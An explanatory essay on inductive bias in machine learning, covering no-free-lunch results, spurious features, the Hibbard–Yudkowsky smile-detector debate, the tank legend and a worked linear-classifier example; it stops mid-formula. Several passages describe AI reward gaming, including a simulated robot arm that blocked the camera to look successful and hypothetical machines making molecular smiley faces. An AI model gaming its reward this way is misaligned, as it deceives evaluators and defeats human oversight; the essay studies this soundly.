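# Inductive bias and the gap between what a learner generalises and what its designer intends

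## Why training data cannot settle which rule is learned

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner, whether a program or a person, prefer one rule over another when both fit its training data equally well. Every learner needs such a bias because any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules disagree about inputs the learner has not seen. In a machine learning system, the bias may not favour the rule the designer intended.

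The problem is easiest to see in supervised learning, where the training data are inputs labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "no cat", or loan applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted". A learning algorithm, or learner, takes these examples and returns a classifier, which is a rule that gives every possible input a label. A classifier is also called a hypothesis when it is one of several candidates. It fits the data if it gives every training example its given label.

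The designer also has a rule in mind, the intended concept, which assigns labels even to inputs nobody has labelled yet. Often the designer cannot write this rule out, which tends to be why they turned to machine learning. An unintended rule is one that fits the training data but differs from the intended concept on some input outside it.

### Eight inputs and 256 classifiers

An input with three yes/no features, A, B and C, can be written as three digits, so 110 has A and B but lacks C. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A classifier answers "yes" or "no" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible classifiers. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the same set-up for bowls of oatmeal, with temperature, colour and smell as the features and "tasty" as the label.

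Suppose the labeller marks 000 and 001 "no", and 110 and 111 "yes". Each label eliminates half of the classifiers still standing, so the count falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and finally 16. The sixteen survivors are simply all the ways of filling in the four blanks that remain. Five of them have short names:

| Rule | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by A | no | no | yes | yes |
| Go by B | yes | yes | no | no |
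| Yes only if A and B are both present | no | no | no | no |
| Yes if A or B is present | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Go by the majority of A, B and C | no | yes | no | yes |

The other eleven are clumsier, such as "go by A, except that 101 is a no". On each unseen input, the sixteen classifiers split evenly between "yes" and "no". "Go by A" and "go by B" both fit the training data perfectly but disagree on all four unseen inputs.

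More labels reduce the number of classifiers that fit, but those that remain still split evenly on every unlabelled input. If the labeller marks the input 100 as "yes", "go by B" no longer fits, and the eight remaining classifiers split four to four on each of the three unlabelled inputs. Realistic problems leave far more classifiers. With twenty yes/no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a designer who labelled a million of them would still have 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ classifiers that fit.

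*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, 2023) quantifies this shortfall as the negative logarithm of the fraction of fitting hypotheses that also generalise well. The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the training data. If only one of the sixteen classifiers is acceptable, the shortfall is −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits, one for each unseen input. If the designer tolerates at most one mistake on the four unseen inputs, five classifiers are acceptable and the shortfall is about 1.7 bits.

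### Bias, and odds that the data leave alone

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...". The term is not a criticism here. Given the input 010, a learner without any bias in Mitchell's sense could only guess at random or decline to answer.

Inductive bias differs from statistical bias, which is the gap between a learner's average prediction and the truth. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths explains that statistical bias depends on the truth, whereas a learner that can only draw straight lines has the same inductive bias whatever the truth is. His example uses noisy points from a quadratic curve. With ten points at a time, a learner free to use eighth-degree polynomials produced very different curves from one sample to the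 next, and a learner restricted to quadratics did much better. With a hundred points, the choice between the two hardly mattered. More data can therefore compensate for the lack of a well-chosen bias, at least across the range the data cover.

Griffiths's preferred way to make inductive bias exact is Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and data $d$,

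$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid d)}{P(h_2 \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid h_1)}{P(d \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the learner's relative confidence in the two hypotheses after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right compares the probability of the data under each hypothesis. If the labels contain no noise, and the choice of which inputs to label does not depend on which hypothesis is true, then the data are equally probable under two hypotheses that both fit them. The ratio is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

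Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, or a rule plus the data it leaves unexplained. Suppose a prior halves a rule's weight for every extra bit, and "go by the majority" takes two bits more to write down than "go by A". The learner then starts at 4 to 1 in favour of "go by A". The odds are still 4 to 1 after the four labels, and a million further examples of 000, 001, 110 and 111 would not change them. The odds between "go by A" and "go by B" start at 1 to 1, since the two descriptions differ by a single letter, and they also stay the same. A preference for short rules can therefore make longer rules unlikely, but it cannot help the learner choose between these two.

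For neural networks, the formula describes behaviour rather than a mechanism someone could inspect, because a network does not store a list of hypotheses with a weight for each.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

No learner chooses better than another when averaged equally over all the rules that fit the data. If the learner picks "go by A", its number of mistakes on the four unseen inputs depends on which of the sixteen surviving rules is true. It makes no mistakes under one rule, one mistake under four rules, two under six, three under four and four under one. The average is two mistakes, the same as expected from flipping a coin, and it would be the same whichever of the sixteen rules the learner picked.

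Wolpert (1996) established the general result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. The target function is the rule that actually generates the labels. If labels are yes/no and every mistake counts the same, any learner's error on inputs outside its training set, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight, is one half. Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, the common practice of holding back parts of the training data, seeing which of several algorithms predicts them best, and using that one. "Anti-cross-validation" uses the algorithm that predicted worst. Averaged over all target functions, the two methods have the same error on inputs outside the training set.

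The result depends on the equal weights. If all target functions are equally likely, each input's label is a separate fair coin toss, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald relay the complaint, from a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well.

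*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures how compressible the labels in real datasets are. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Nearly all random strings are incompressible, and at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The team trained networks on two standard collections of small images and a range of tabular datasets, then added up the bits needed to store the compressed network, the code to run it and a correction for the labels it got wrong. For the image collections and most of the tables, this total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to list the labels one by one. For the image labels, the team rejected the hypothesis of uniformly random labelling with very high confidence.

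They also rearranged tables of numbers, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still did well, although the images had no spatial structure. So real problems share a good deal of structure, and one kind of learner can exploit it across fields that look unrelated.

Wolpert does not think this refutes him. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and denies that he ever recommended it as a picture of the world. How well a learner does depends on how closely its preferences match the problems it meets, and knowing that those problems are not uniformly random does not tell anyone which learner's preferences match them. That is correct, but it is a weaker claim than "all learners are equivalent". Under a particular non-uniform distribution,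 some learners can be better than others on average, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that this happens with a prior that favours short descriptions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it was up to Wolpert to justify the equal weights, and they rely instead on a weaker theorem that needs no weights. According to this theorem, every learner that uses only data does badly on some problem where another such learner does well. In the eight-input example, a learner that chooses "go by A" after seeing the four labels gets every unseen input wrong if the truth is "go by B", while a learner that chooses "go by B" gets them all right.

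The weaker theorem is enough to account for the gap between the learned rule and the intended rule. Goldblum and colleagues explain well why machine learning works at all, given how badly it would do on random labels. But compressible labels only show that some short rule reproduces the labels in the dataset, and "go by A" and "go by B" are both short rules that do so. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from a model's failure on inputs unlike its training data, and the second is the relevant one for this pair of rules.

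### Where a neural network keeps its bias

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them gradually to bring the formula's outputs closer to the training labels. At least five parts of this setup can contribute to the inductive bias.

- The architecture, meaning the layout of the formula and the arithmetic at each step. Networks built from one popular component, the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, carry on in a straight line beyond their training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, discuss what follows for a network trained on points from the curve $x^2$: it approximates the curve where it has data and leaves it further out, because the curve bends and the network does not. Small changes to the components matter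 too. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained over 6,000 small language models and altered little besides the functions that play the ReLU's role, which took 128 numbers to specify. Versions tuned for mathematics questions did worse than standard ones on ordinary prose and code.
- The initial weights. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fit the same data and label unseen inputs differently. Random weights also have tendencies in common. Goldblum and colleagues sampled short sequences from language models that had received no training whatever and got repetitive ones far more often than chance would give, a simplicity bias (a tendency to prefer what is simple by some stated measure, here the length of the repeating unit). Teney (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, traces such preferences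 to particular components and argues that a designer could build networks with a bias towards any level of complexity.
- The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Many researchers credit it with steering networks towards rules that generalise. Goldblum and colleagues doubt that it does much of the work, and point to networks that generalise well without the usual optimisers. Their evidence concerns overall accuracy, though, so it leaves open whether the optimiser tips the balance between two rules that are equally accurate.
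- The stopping point. A network can pass through several rules on its way to a perfect fit. The usual recipe, as in BYU's *Inductive Bias*, a set of university course slides, is to keep some training examples aside as a validation set, watch the error on them after each pass through the rest, and go back to the best version once the error stops improving.
- Earlier training. Developers rarely start from random weights now. They take a model that has already learned from a huge general collection and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Whatever the model picked up before then acts as a bias on what it makes of the new examples. In the sequence experiment, models with earlier training on text leaned even more towards simple sequences than untrained ones did.

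A designer has some control over all five, but can rarely predict how a given change will affect the learner's output on a particular unseen input.

### The rule the learner picks and the rule the designer wanted

Which rule the learner picks and which rule the designer wanted are separate questions, though they are easily confused. The first depends on the learner and its data, and anyone can investigate it by giving the trained classifier a 100 or a 010 and looking at the output. The second is a fact about the designer, so neither experiments on the network nor the four training labels can reveal it.

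Suppose the designer wanted "go by A". Then B is a spurious feature, meaning a property that goes with the label in training but not everywhere the system will run. If the designer had wanted "go by B", A would be the spurious feature, and the training data would be identical. So a learner that settles on "go by B" has not necessarily malfunctioned. It found a rule that fits the data, as instructed, and whether that rule is a good one depends on information nobody gave it. The designer may not have chosen between the two rules either. If every input they thought about had both A and B or neither, they may still need to work out what they want for 101.

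The two questions also call for different remedies. If the designer knows which rule they want but the learner learns a different one, the designer can change the learner or the data. Changing the optimiser will not help a designer who has not decided which rule they want.

### What a held-out test can and cannot catch

Designers normally judge a classifier by a held-out test rather than by its performance on its training data. Before training, they set aside some labelled examples from the same source as the rest, then check the finished classifier on those.

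As a guard against accidental fits this works very well. Goldblum and colleagues consider a designer who compares 100 million models and picks the best using 20,000 held-out examples. One might expect the winner to be merely lucky. With probability above 99 per cent, they calculate, its error on fresh examples will exceed its error on the held-out ones by less than 3.4 percentage points. (The formula they use is $\sqrt{(\ln N + \ln 1/\delta)/2n}$, with $N$ models, $n$ examples and a failure probability of $\delta$. With $\delta$ at one per cent it gives about 2.4 points, so the published figure is if anything cautious.)

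The guarantee covers fresh examples from the same source. In the eight-input example, suppose the designer trains on only 000 and 110 and holds out 001 and 111. Sixty-four classifiers fit the two training examples. Testing on the held-out examples rules out 48 of them, including "yes if exactly one of A and C is present", which gets both wrong. The 16 that pass include both "go by A" and "go by B". The held-out inputs have a new value of C, but they can't separate these two rules because the source never produces A without B or B without A.

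A larger test from that source would not help if the two rules agree on everything the source produces, because their scores would be identical. Rules seldom agree so completely on real sources, so suppose A and B disagree on one input in every 10,000. A test of 1,000 examples then has about a 90 per cent chance of including no such input. A test of 20,000 will probably include one or two, but they change the score by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, and nobody will notice them without checking the errors one at a time. For the same reason, stopping training at the lowest error on a validation set from that source cannot reliably favour A over B.

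The problem appears under distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a system trained on and those it later receives. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) represents this as two probability distributions, one that generates the training examples and one under which the error is measured. The correct labelling rule can stay the same while the distribution of inputs changes. If A and B differ on half of the new inputs, a classifier that relies on the wrong one is wrong half the time, even though it scored almost perfectly on a held-out test.

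One labelled example of 100 would have decided between the two rules. But the designer would have to notice that A and B are separate features before asking for one, and photographs do not come with a list of their features. Pérez-Guijarro proves a related theorem. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are problems that a learner with limited computing time can learn from a well-chosen training distribution, but not from the distribution on which it will be tested. In his first construction, the helpful training distribution carries the missing information in how often each input appears, not in the labels. His second construction allows only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently, and it works because some labelled inputs are far more informative than others, as 100 is here. He leaves open whether more natural examples of the second kind exist.

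## The smile detector and the tank detector: a dispute from 2001 to today

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should love people, and that their designers could do this by training a classifier. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to give the machines emotions instead of laws. He had little faith in laws for robots because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

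In his plan, people first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire what those machines have learned into more complex ones, as values. The complex machines use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours and does more of whatever raises a numerical signal called the reward. The reward goes up when the hard-wired detector registers happy people and down when it registers unhappy ones.

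Hibbard saw several ways for this to go wrong. If a machine maximised average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might raise its score, so he took a mother's love for each of her children as his model. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machines any interests of their own. These worries were about how to use the detector's output. He did not ask whether a detector trained on happy people would learn to recognise happiness, or only something that goes with happiness in the examples.

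Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised that question on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a happiness drug would set off the detector, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The system would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this describes a reflex. An intelligent machine would have a model of the world that linked happiness with family, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and the attachment grows much richer. Hibbard added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

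The baby is a fair example of a learner that starts from crude signals and learns roughly what people would want it to. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a baby is born with a human brain, whose inductive bias may explain the result.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

The argument resumed in June 2006 over a draft of Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure, and asked whether a superintelligence with such values would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Alongside this, he told the story of a network that the US Army supposedly trained to detect tanks, but that learned to detect the weather.

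In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a detector that recognises human expressions better than a person does, and that the detector "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures.

The next day Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the network's size is irrelevant. A galaxy-sized network could have learned the same rule from the Army's photos, and that rule is foolish only compared with the one the programmers intended. He also argued that the programmers would never get to correct the mistake. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular faces, so there are none for anyone to label "not a smile". Once it can make them, there are so many that they outweigh the programmers' frowns.

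Hibbard then asked whether Yudkowsky was describing a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. In *Reply to AIRisk*, his public response to the chapter, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because they make the machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple networks can learn that distinction.

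Yudkowsky agreed that they can. He wrote on 12 June that any two different images are different strings of ones and zeros, so a program can tell them apart by comparing the strings. But nothing in an image marks it as a positive or a negative example, so telling images apart is not enough to classify them. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. If the programmers had wanted a weather detector, and a slightly different learner given the same photos and labels had learned to detect tanks, they would have been dismayed and called that network stupid too.

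Three days later Hibbard argued that people mostly agree about how to classify things, and certainly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. An intelligent enough mind would learn to match their classifications "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". By this time he had given up the hard-wired detector. In a design he published in 2004, one set of learning processes keeps relearning what human happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward, while another set learns how to act. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because agreement is one more category the machine has to learn. He thought it might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

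Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the charge of contradiction. A machine can distinguish two things and still put them in the same class, as people do with a smile and a photograph of a smile. Hibbard's 2001 plan also has a weakness that his answer does not address. The relatively simple machines learn the detector, which then stays fixed, so the later machine's reward still depends on what the earlier ones learned, however well it comes to understand happiness.

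The 2004 design repairs this, and Yudkowsky dismissed it too quickly. If the detector keeps learning, people can label a new kind of case when it first appears. That helps only if they notice the case and the machine cannot yet make them agree with it.

### The argument of *Magical Categories*

The fullest statement of the objection is Yudkowsky's August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He counts the possible concepts to show how little the labels determine. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept classifies every possible image as positive or negative, so there are $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ concepts.

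This is a larger version of the calculation that gave 256 classifiers for eight inputs. A learner that relied on elimination alone would need a label for every possible image. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". But we cannot tell from the count whether a particular learner's bias is good or bad.

He then imagines a machine that trains on eleven labelled items, grows into a superintelligence and meets eleven new ones. The new items include nanofactories, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Two classifications fit the training data:

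| Items | What the user wants | What the machine might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Training: three smiles | smile | smile |
| Training: four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | not a smile | not a smile |
| New: one smile | smile | smile |
| New: two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | not a smile | not a smile |
| New: two molecular smiley faces | not a smile | smile |

In his email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky used an earlier version of these lists, with dogs in place of the frowns. The negatives in that version were only dogs, cats, boats and cars, so a learner could make the even simpler mistake of learning "any human face", which fits the data as well as "smile" does. The frowns rule that out, but no item in either training list shows how to classify the molecular faces.

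Yudkowsky writes that the classification the machine will choose is a property of how it performs induction, the correct classification is a property of the user's preferences, and neither is a property of the training data. Hibbard's reply treats the rule the learner picks and the rule the designer wanted as the same. He was sure that a capable machine would reject the molecular faces because rejecting them is obviously right, but this is obvious only to someone who already has his preferences.

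Hibbard could add some molecular smiley faces to the negative examples, which would deal with that case. Yudkowsky answers that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could produce, and would have to argue about some of them before they knew what they wanted.

Here he also claims that some of the considerations behind a person's judgement leave no trace in the training data. He describes the labels as a shadow cast by the labeller's decision process, and any part of that process that was idle during the labelling casts no shadow. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case raised the question of whether switching off her life support would be murder. Suppose a machine had learned "living" and "dead" from pictures of people in ancient Greece. Nobody then was on life support with severe brain damage, so the labeller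 would never have had to think about such a patient. No learner could recover the labeller's view of the Schiavo case from those labels, however good its bias, because the labeller never used that view and may not have had one.

Yudkowsky argues that Hibbard makes two errors. First, Hibbard underestimates how complicated concepts shaped by human values are, because people don't notice most of the work they do in applying them. Second, he assumes that a superintelligence would find the same answers absurd that a person would. Together, these errors produce what Yudkowsky calls a magical category, a simple word that is supposed to supply all the behaviour the designer wants.

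At the end of the essay he raises a separate problem. Even if the detector matched Hibbard's own use of "smile" on every human facial expression, a powerful machine rewarded for smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The classifier would have learned exactly the intended concept, and the mistake would be using it as a goal. Hibbard could fairly reply that he wanted happiness, not smiles, but his detector still has to work from faces, voices and bodies, and a machine can tamper with all of those.

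### The tank story and where it came from

In Yudkowsky's telling, Army researchers had 200 photographs, 100 of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a neural network on 50 of each until it labelled them all correctly. To check that it hadn't just memorised them, they ran it on the 100 photos they had kept back, and it got every one right. The Pentagon then tried the network on its own photos, where it did no better than chance. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers' photos of tanks were taken on cloudy days and their photos of empty forest on sunny days.

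The held-out photos had the same link between tanks and clouds, so they could not expose the mistake. The Pentagon's photos presumably had no such link.

Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact". The story is probably not fact. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects tellings from 1992 to 2017, and almost every detail varies between them, including which photos were sunny. In the earliest known printed version, from 1992, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. By 1998 a web page by Neil Fraser had the tanks under cloud, as Yudkowsky does.

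In other versions of the story, the network detects the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer came back after lunch, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In some versions the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, and the tanks in the sun are American in one version and Soviet in another. One man remembers hearing the story in 1984 told about pigeons rather than a network.

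The Dreyfus brothers called the tank story a legend. Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it almost word for word in a book published the same year as the brothers' account, but left out "the legend of". Kaufman also found it suspicious that the story lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts, and that nobody from such a project has ever come forward to correct the details.

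The story may have originated with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who says it comes from him in an email included in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, an online discussion of the story. He recalls a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where someone presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin remarked that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he does not say that anyone checked.

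Branwen suspects that the speaker was presenting the work of L. N. Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. This is a guess, since Fredkin names nobody. If it is right, the network may well not have relied on brightness, because a report from the same line of research describes reducing each photo to its edges, which removes overall brightness. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would also explain why no rebuttal appeared. People could then have retold Fredkin's question until it became a claim.

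The argument from the two lists of smiles and frowns is equally strong whether or not the tank story is true. But it shows only that a learner could settle on the unintended rule. Establishing how often this happens requires evidence, which a legend does not provide.

Branwen thinks this particular failure is unlikely with modern methods. Developers routinely brighten, darken and crop their training photos at random, which makes overall brightness a poor clue. They also tend to start from networks that have already learned to detect edges and shapes from a million or more varied images. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe tested one such network on a picture of a tank and found that covering the treads changed its output, but covering the sky made little difference.

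Similar failures do happen, however. Branwen quotes the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects. Students photographed the specimens one box at a time, and each box held a single class. The insects were in alcohol, which formed bubbles that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then the team mapped which parts of each picture influenced the classifier's output, and found that it was identifying classes by the bubbles instead of the insects.

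Dietterich's lesson was to randomise the order even if you don't know what you are controlling for. This helps a designer who cannot list the features in a photograph. If the students had photographed the specimens in random order, the link between bubbles and species would have disappeared without anyone having to think about bubbles.

Complete failures like the one in the legend seem to be less common. Branwen cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier trained on one image collection scored 57 per cent there and 36 per cent on another. That is a large drop, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars.

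### Whether later models refute the essay

In the 2020s several readers returned to *Magical Categories* and judged it too pessimistic. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks trained on records of games now play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to evaluate positions. One critic also put the case of the molecular smiley faces to a language model, and it gave the answer a person would want. On this view the enormous number of possible concepts was never the important thing, because the inductive biases of real networks turned out to be good. (Whether counting hypotheses shows anything at all is a wider dispute, which also bears on the goals of trained AI.)

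The chess example counts against the essay's ridicule, but it applies poorly to human values because nobody has a rule for happiness like the rules that define winning in chess. Those rules determine who has won in every position anyone will ever reach, so the designer's intended concept and the source of the labels are the same.

The smiley-face test is more relevant, but it is imperfect. Language models learn from large collections of online text, and by the 2020s people had been discussing molecular smiley faces online for well over a decade. The machine in Yudkowsky's example had difficulty precisely because it had never encountered one. A better test would use a case nobody has written about, though it would be harder to mark because people have not yet decided what they think about some such cases.

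Still, leaked answers alone are unlikely to explain the result, since language models also deal sensibly with many odd cases that no one wrote down for them in advance. Part of the explanation may be the difference in training data. Hibbard's detector would have learned from labelled faces and voices, whereas language models learn from text in which people explain why they want things, including their arguments about life support. That text contains a good deal of information about considerations that pictures of ancient Greeks don't show. Yudkowsky advised stepping outside induction on human-labelled examples. Training on ordinary text arguably does this in part, though he did not foresee it in the essay.

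Defenders of the essay reply that the model's answer is no evidence about its goals. Developers train language models to give answers that human raters score highly, so a system whose only goal was high scores would also condemn the molecular faces. The critics respond that this concedes their point, because to know which answer raters like, the model must already have learned where people draw the line, which was supposed to be the hard part.

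I think the critics read the essay more accurately, because Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication", by which he means conveying the boundaries of categories like "good" to the machine. He says that only a novice thinks the problem is to coerce a machine that has desires of its own.

### Recognising a category and pursuing it

The defenders' distinction is still real, and it had already come up in the 2006 exchange. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that Hibbard's machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that Powell would never do this, because he knew what people want. A machine that recognised happiness and understood people as well as Powell did would know it too, Hibbard argued, and he asked why it would then do something to people that they clearly would not want. Powell answered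 that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would care only about what makes them happy.

Powell had found the gap in Hibbard's reasoning. Knowing that people would hate something affects what a machine does only if its goals refer to what people would hate. A con artist, for example, understands what the victim wants but does not aim to provide it.

The distinction matters more in some designs than in others. In Hibbard's design, the detector supplies the reward, so a more accurate detector gives the machine a better target. A system that learned about human happiness from text, but acquired its goals from another part of its training, could have goals quite unrelated to that knowledge.

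Matthew Barnett took up the question in 2023 in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument". He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected it to be hard to produce a function that designers could consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones, not that they had predicted AI would never understand human values. He claimed that language models now came close to being such a function, citing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which could judge everyday outcomes about as well as most people. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into a system's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that his arguments had always been about preferences.

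"Always" is hard to reconcile with *Magical Categories*, which is mostly about where a learner will draw a boundary. But Barnett's function does not fully solve the problem either. Using a model's judgements as a reward repeats Hibbard's plan with a much better detector, which now has to remain accurate when a system searches for whatever scores well. Its accuracy on everyday outcomes is a poor guide to its accuracy on the outcomes that search finds, for the same reason that a held-out test is a poor guide to performance under distribution shift. One partial remedy is a learner that asks people about doubtful cases instead of guessing.

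Branwen describes a small version of this going wrong in a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. A neural network learned to predict how humans would evaluate a simulated robot arm, and its predictions served as the arm's reward. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and its target, so that it appeared to have reached the target when it had not. If the evaluators watched through the same camera, the network may have predicted their approval perfectly.

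## A linear classifier whose bias can be worked out by hand

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about a learner that nobody had built, so neither could calculate which rule it would learn. For a small enough learner, the calculation takes a few lines. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The label is "yes" if this total, called the score, is positive and "no" if it is negative. With two features, the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$.

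### Two training points and three optimisers

Suppose the labeller marks the input (1, 2) "yes" and the input (−1, −2) "no". A classifier fits both points whenever $w_1 + 2w_2$ is positive, which is true of half of all possible pairs of weights. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the second feature, fit both points, and so do the weights (0, 1), which ignore the first. The weights (−1, 1) also fit, although they make the first feature evidence for "no".

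Designers usually start from weights of zero and adjust them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on the training data. A common choice is the logistic loss, which for these two points adds up to

$$L(w) = 2\log\left(1 + e^{-(w_1 + 2w_2)}\right).$$

The loss keeps falling as $w_1 + 2w_2$ grows, but never reaches zero. To decide on a step, an optimiser looks at the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight:

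$$\nabla L(w) = -\frac{2}{1 + e^{\,w_1 + 2w_2}}\,(1,\ 2).$$

The fraction shrinks as training goes on, but the second slope is always twice the first. How the weights change depends on how the optimiser uses the slopes.

- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope, so the weights move along (1, 2).
- Sign descent ignores the size of each slope and uses only its sign. Both weights grow equally, along (1, 1).
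- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope. That is always the second, so the weights move along (0, 1).

All three fit the training data after a single step and can push the loss as close to zero as the designer likes. They disagree on the new input (1, −0.8). Gradient descent's weights of (1, 2) give a score of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which means "no". Sign descent gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which means "yes", and coordinate descent gives −0.8, which means "no".

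The new input can be split into a part along (1, 2), the direction of the training points, and a part at right angles to it: (1, −0.8) = −0.12 × (1, 2) + 0.56 × (2, −1). The training points contain no information about the second direction, (2, −1). Gradient descent starting from zero never moves the weights in that direction, so its "no" depends only on the first part, which is small. Sign descent gives the second direction enough weight to reverse the answer, though the labels don't determine how either method treats that direction.

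### Quarts and gallons

Suppose the second feature is a volume in quarts, measured from some usual level so that it can be negative, and a colleague converts it to gallons. A gallon is four quarts, so the training points become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and the new input becomes (1, −0.2). Gradient descent now moves along (1, 0.5). The new input's score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so its label changes from "no" to "yes".

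Converted back to quarts, the new weights point along (1, 0.125). The classifier's reliance on the second feature has fallen by a factor of sixteen. The smaller numbers make the slope for that weight a quarter as steep, so the weight grows a quarter as fast, and it then multiplies a number a quarter of the size. Shrinking the second feature by only about 21 per cent would have been enough to change the label.

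Coordinate descent changes even more abruptly. In gallons the first slope is steeper, so it drops the second feature and uses only the first. Sign descent still leads to "yes", so all three optimisers now produce the label that only sign descent produced before the conversion.

A common precaution is to standardise the features, which means dividing each by its typical spread in the training data. Here that turns the training points into (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and gradient descent leads to "yes" whichever unit the records used. But standardising is also a bias, because it assumes that a typical variation in one feature matters as much as a typical variation in any other.

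The labels don't change the prior odds between rules that fit them, so here the unit and the optimiser determined which rule was learned. A designer might well choose quarts because the records used them, and the optimiser because it was the software's default. The designer probably wouldn't have been thinking about inputs like (1, −0.8), whose label those choices determined.

### The maximum-margin theorem

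Two mirror-image points are a special case because the gradient never changes direction. With more points it does, and it is less obvious where the weights will end up. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked this out for any linearly separable dataset, meaning one that some linear classifier fits perfectly.

The answer depends on the margin, which is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training point. If $y_n$ is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the margin of the weights $w$ is

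$$\min_n \frac{y_n\,(w \cdot x_n)}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

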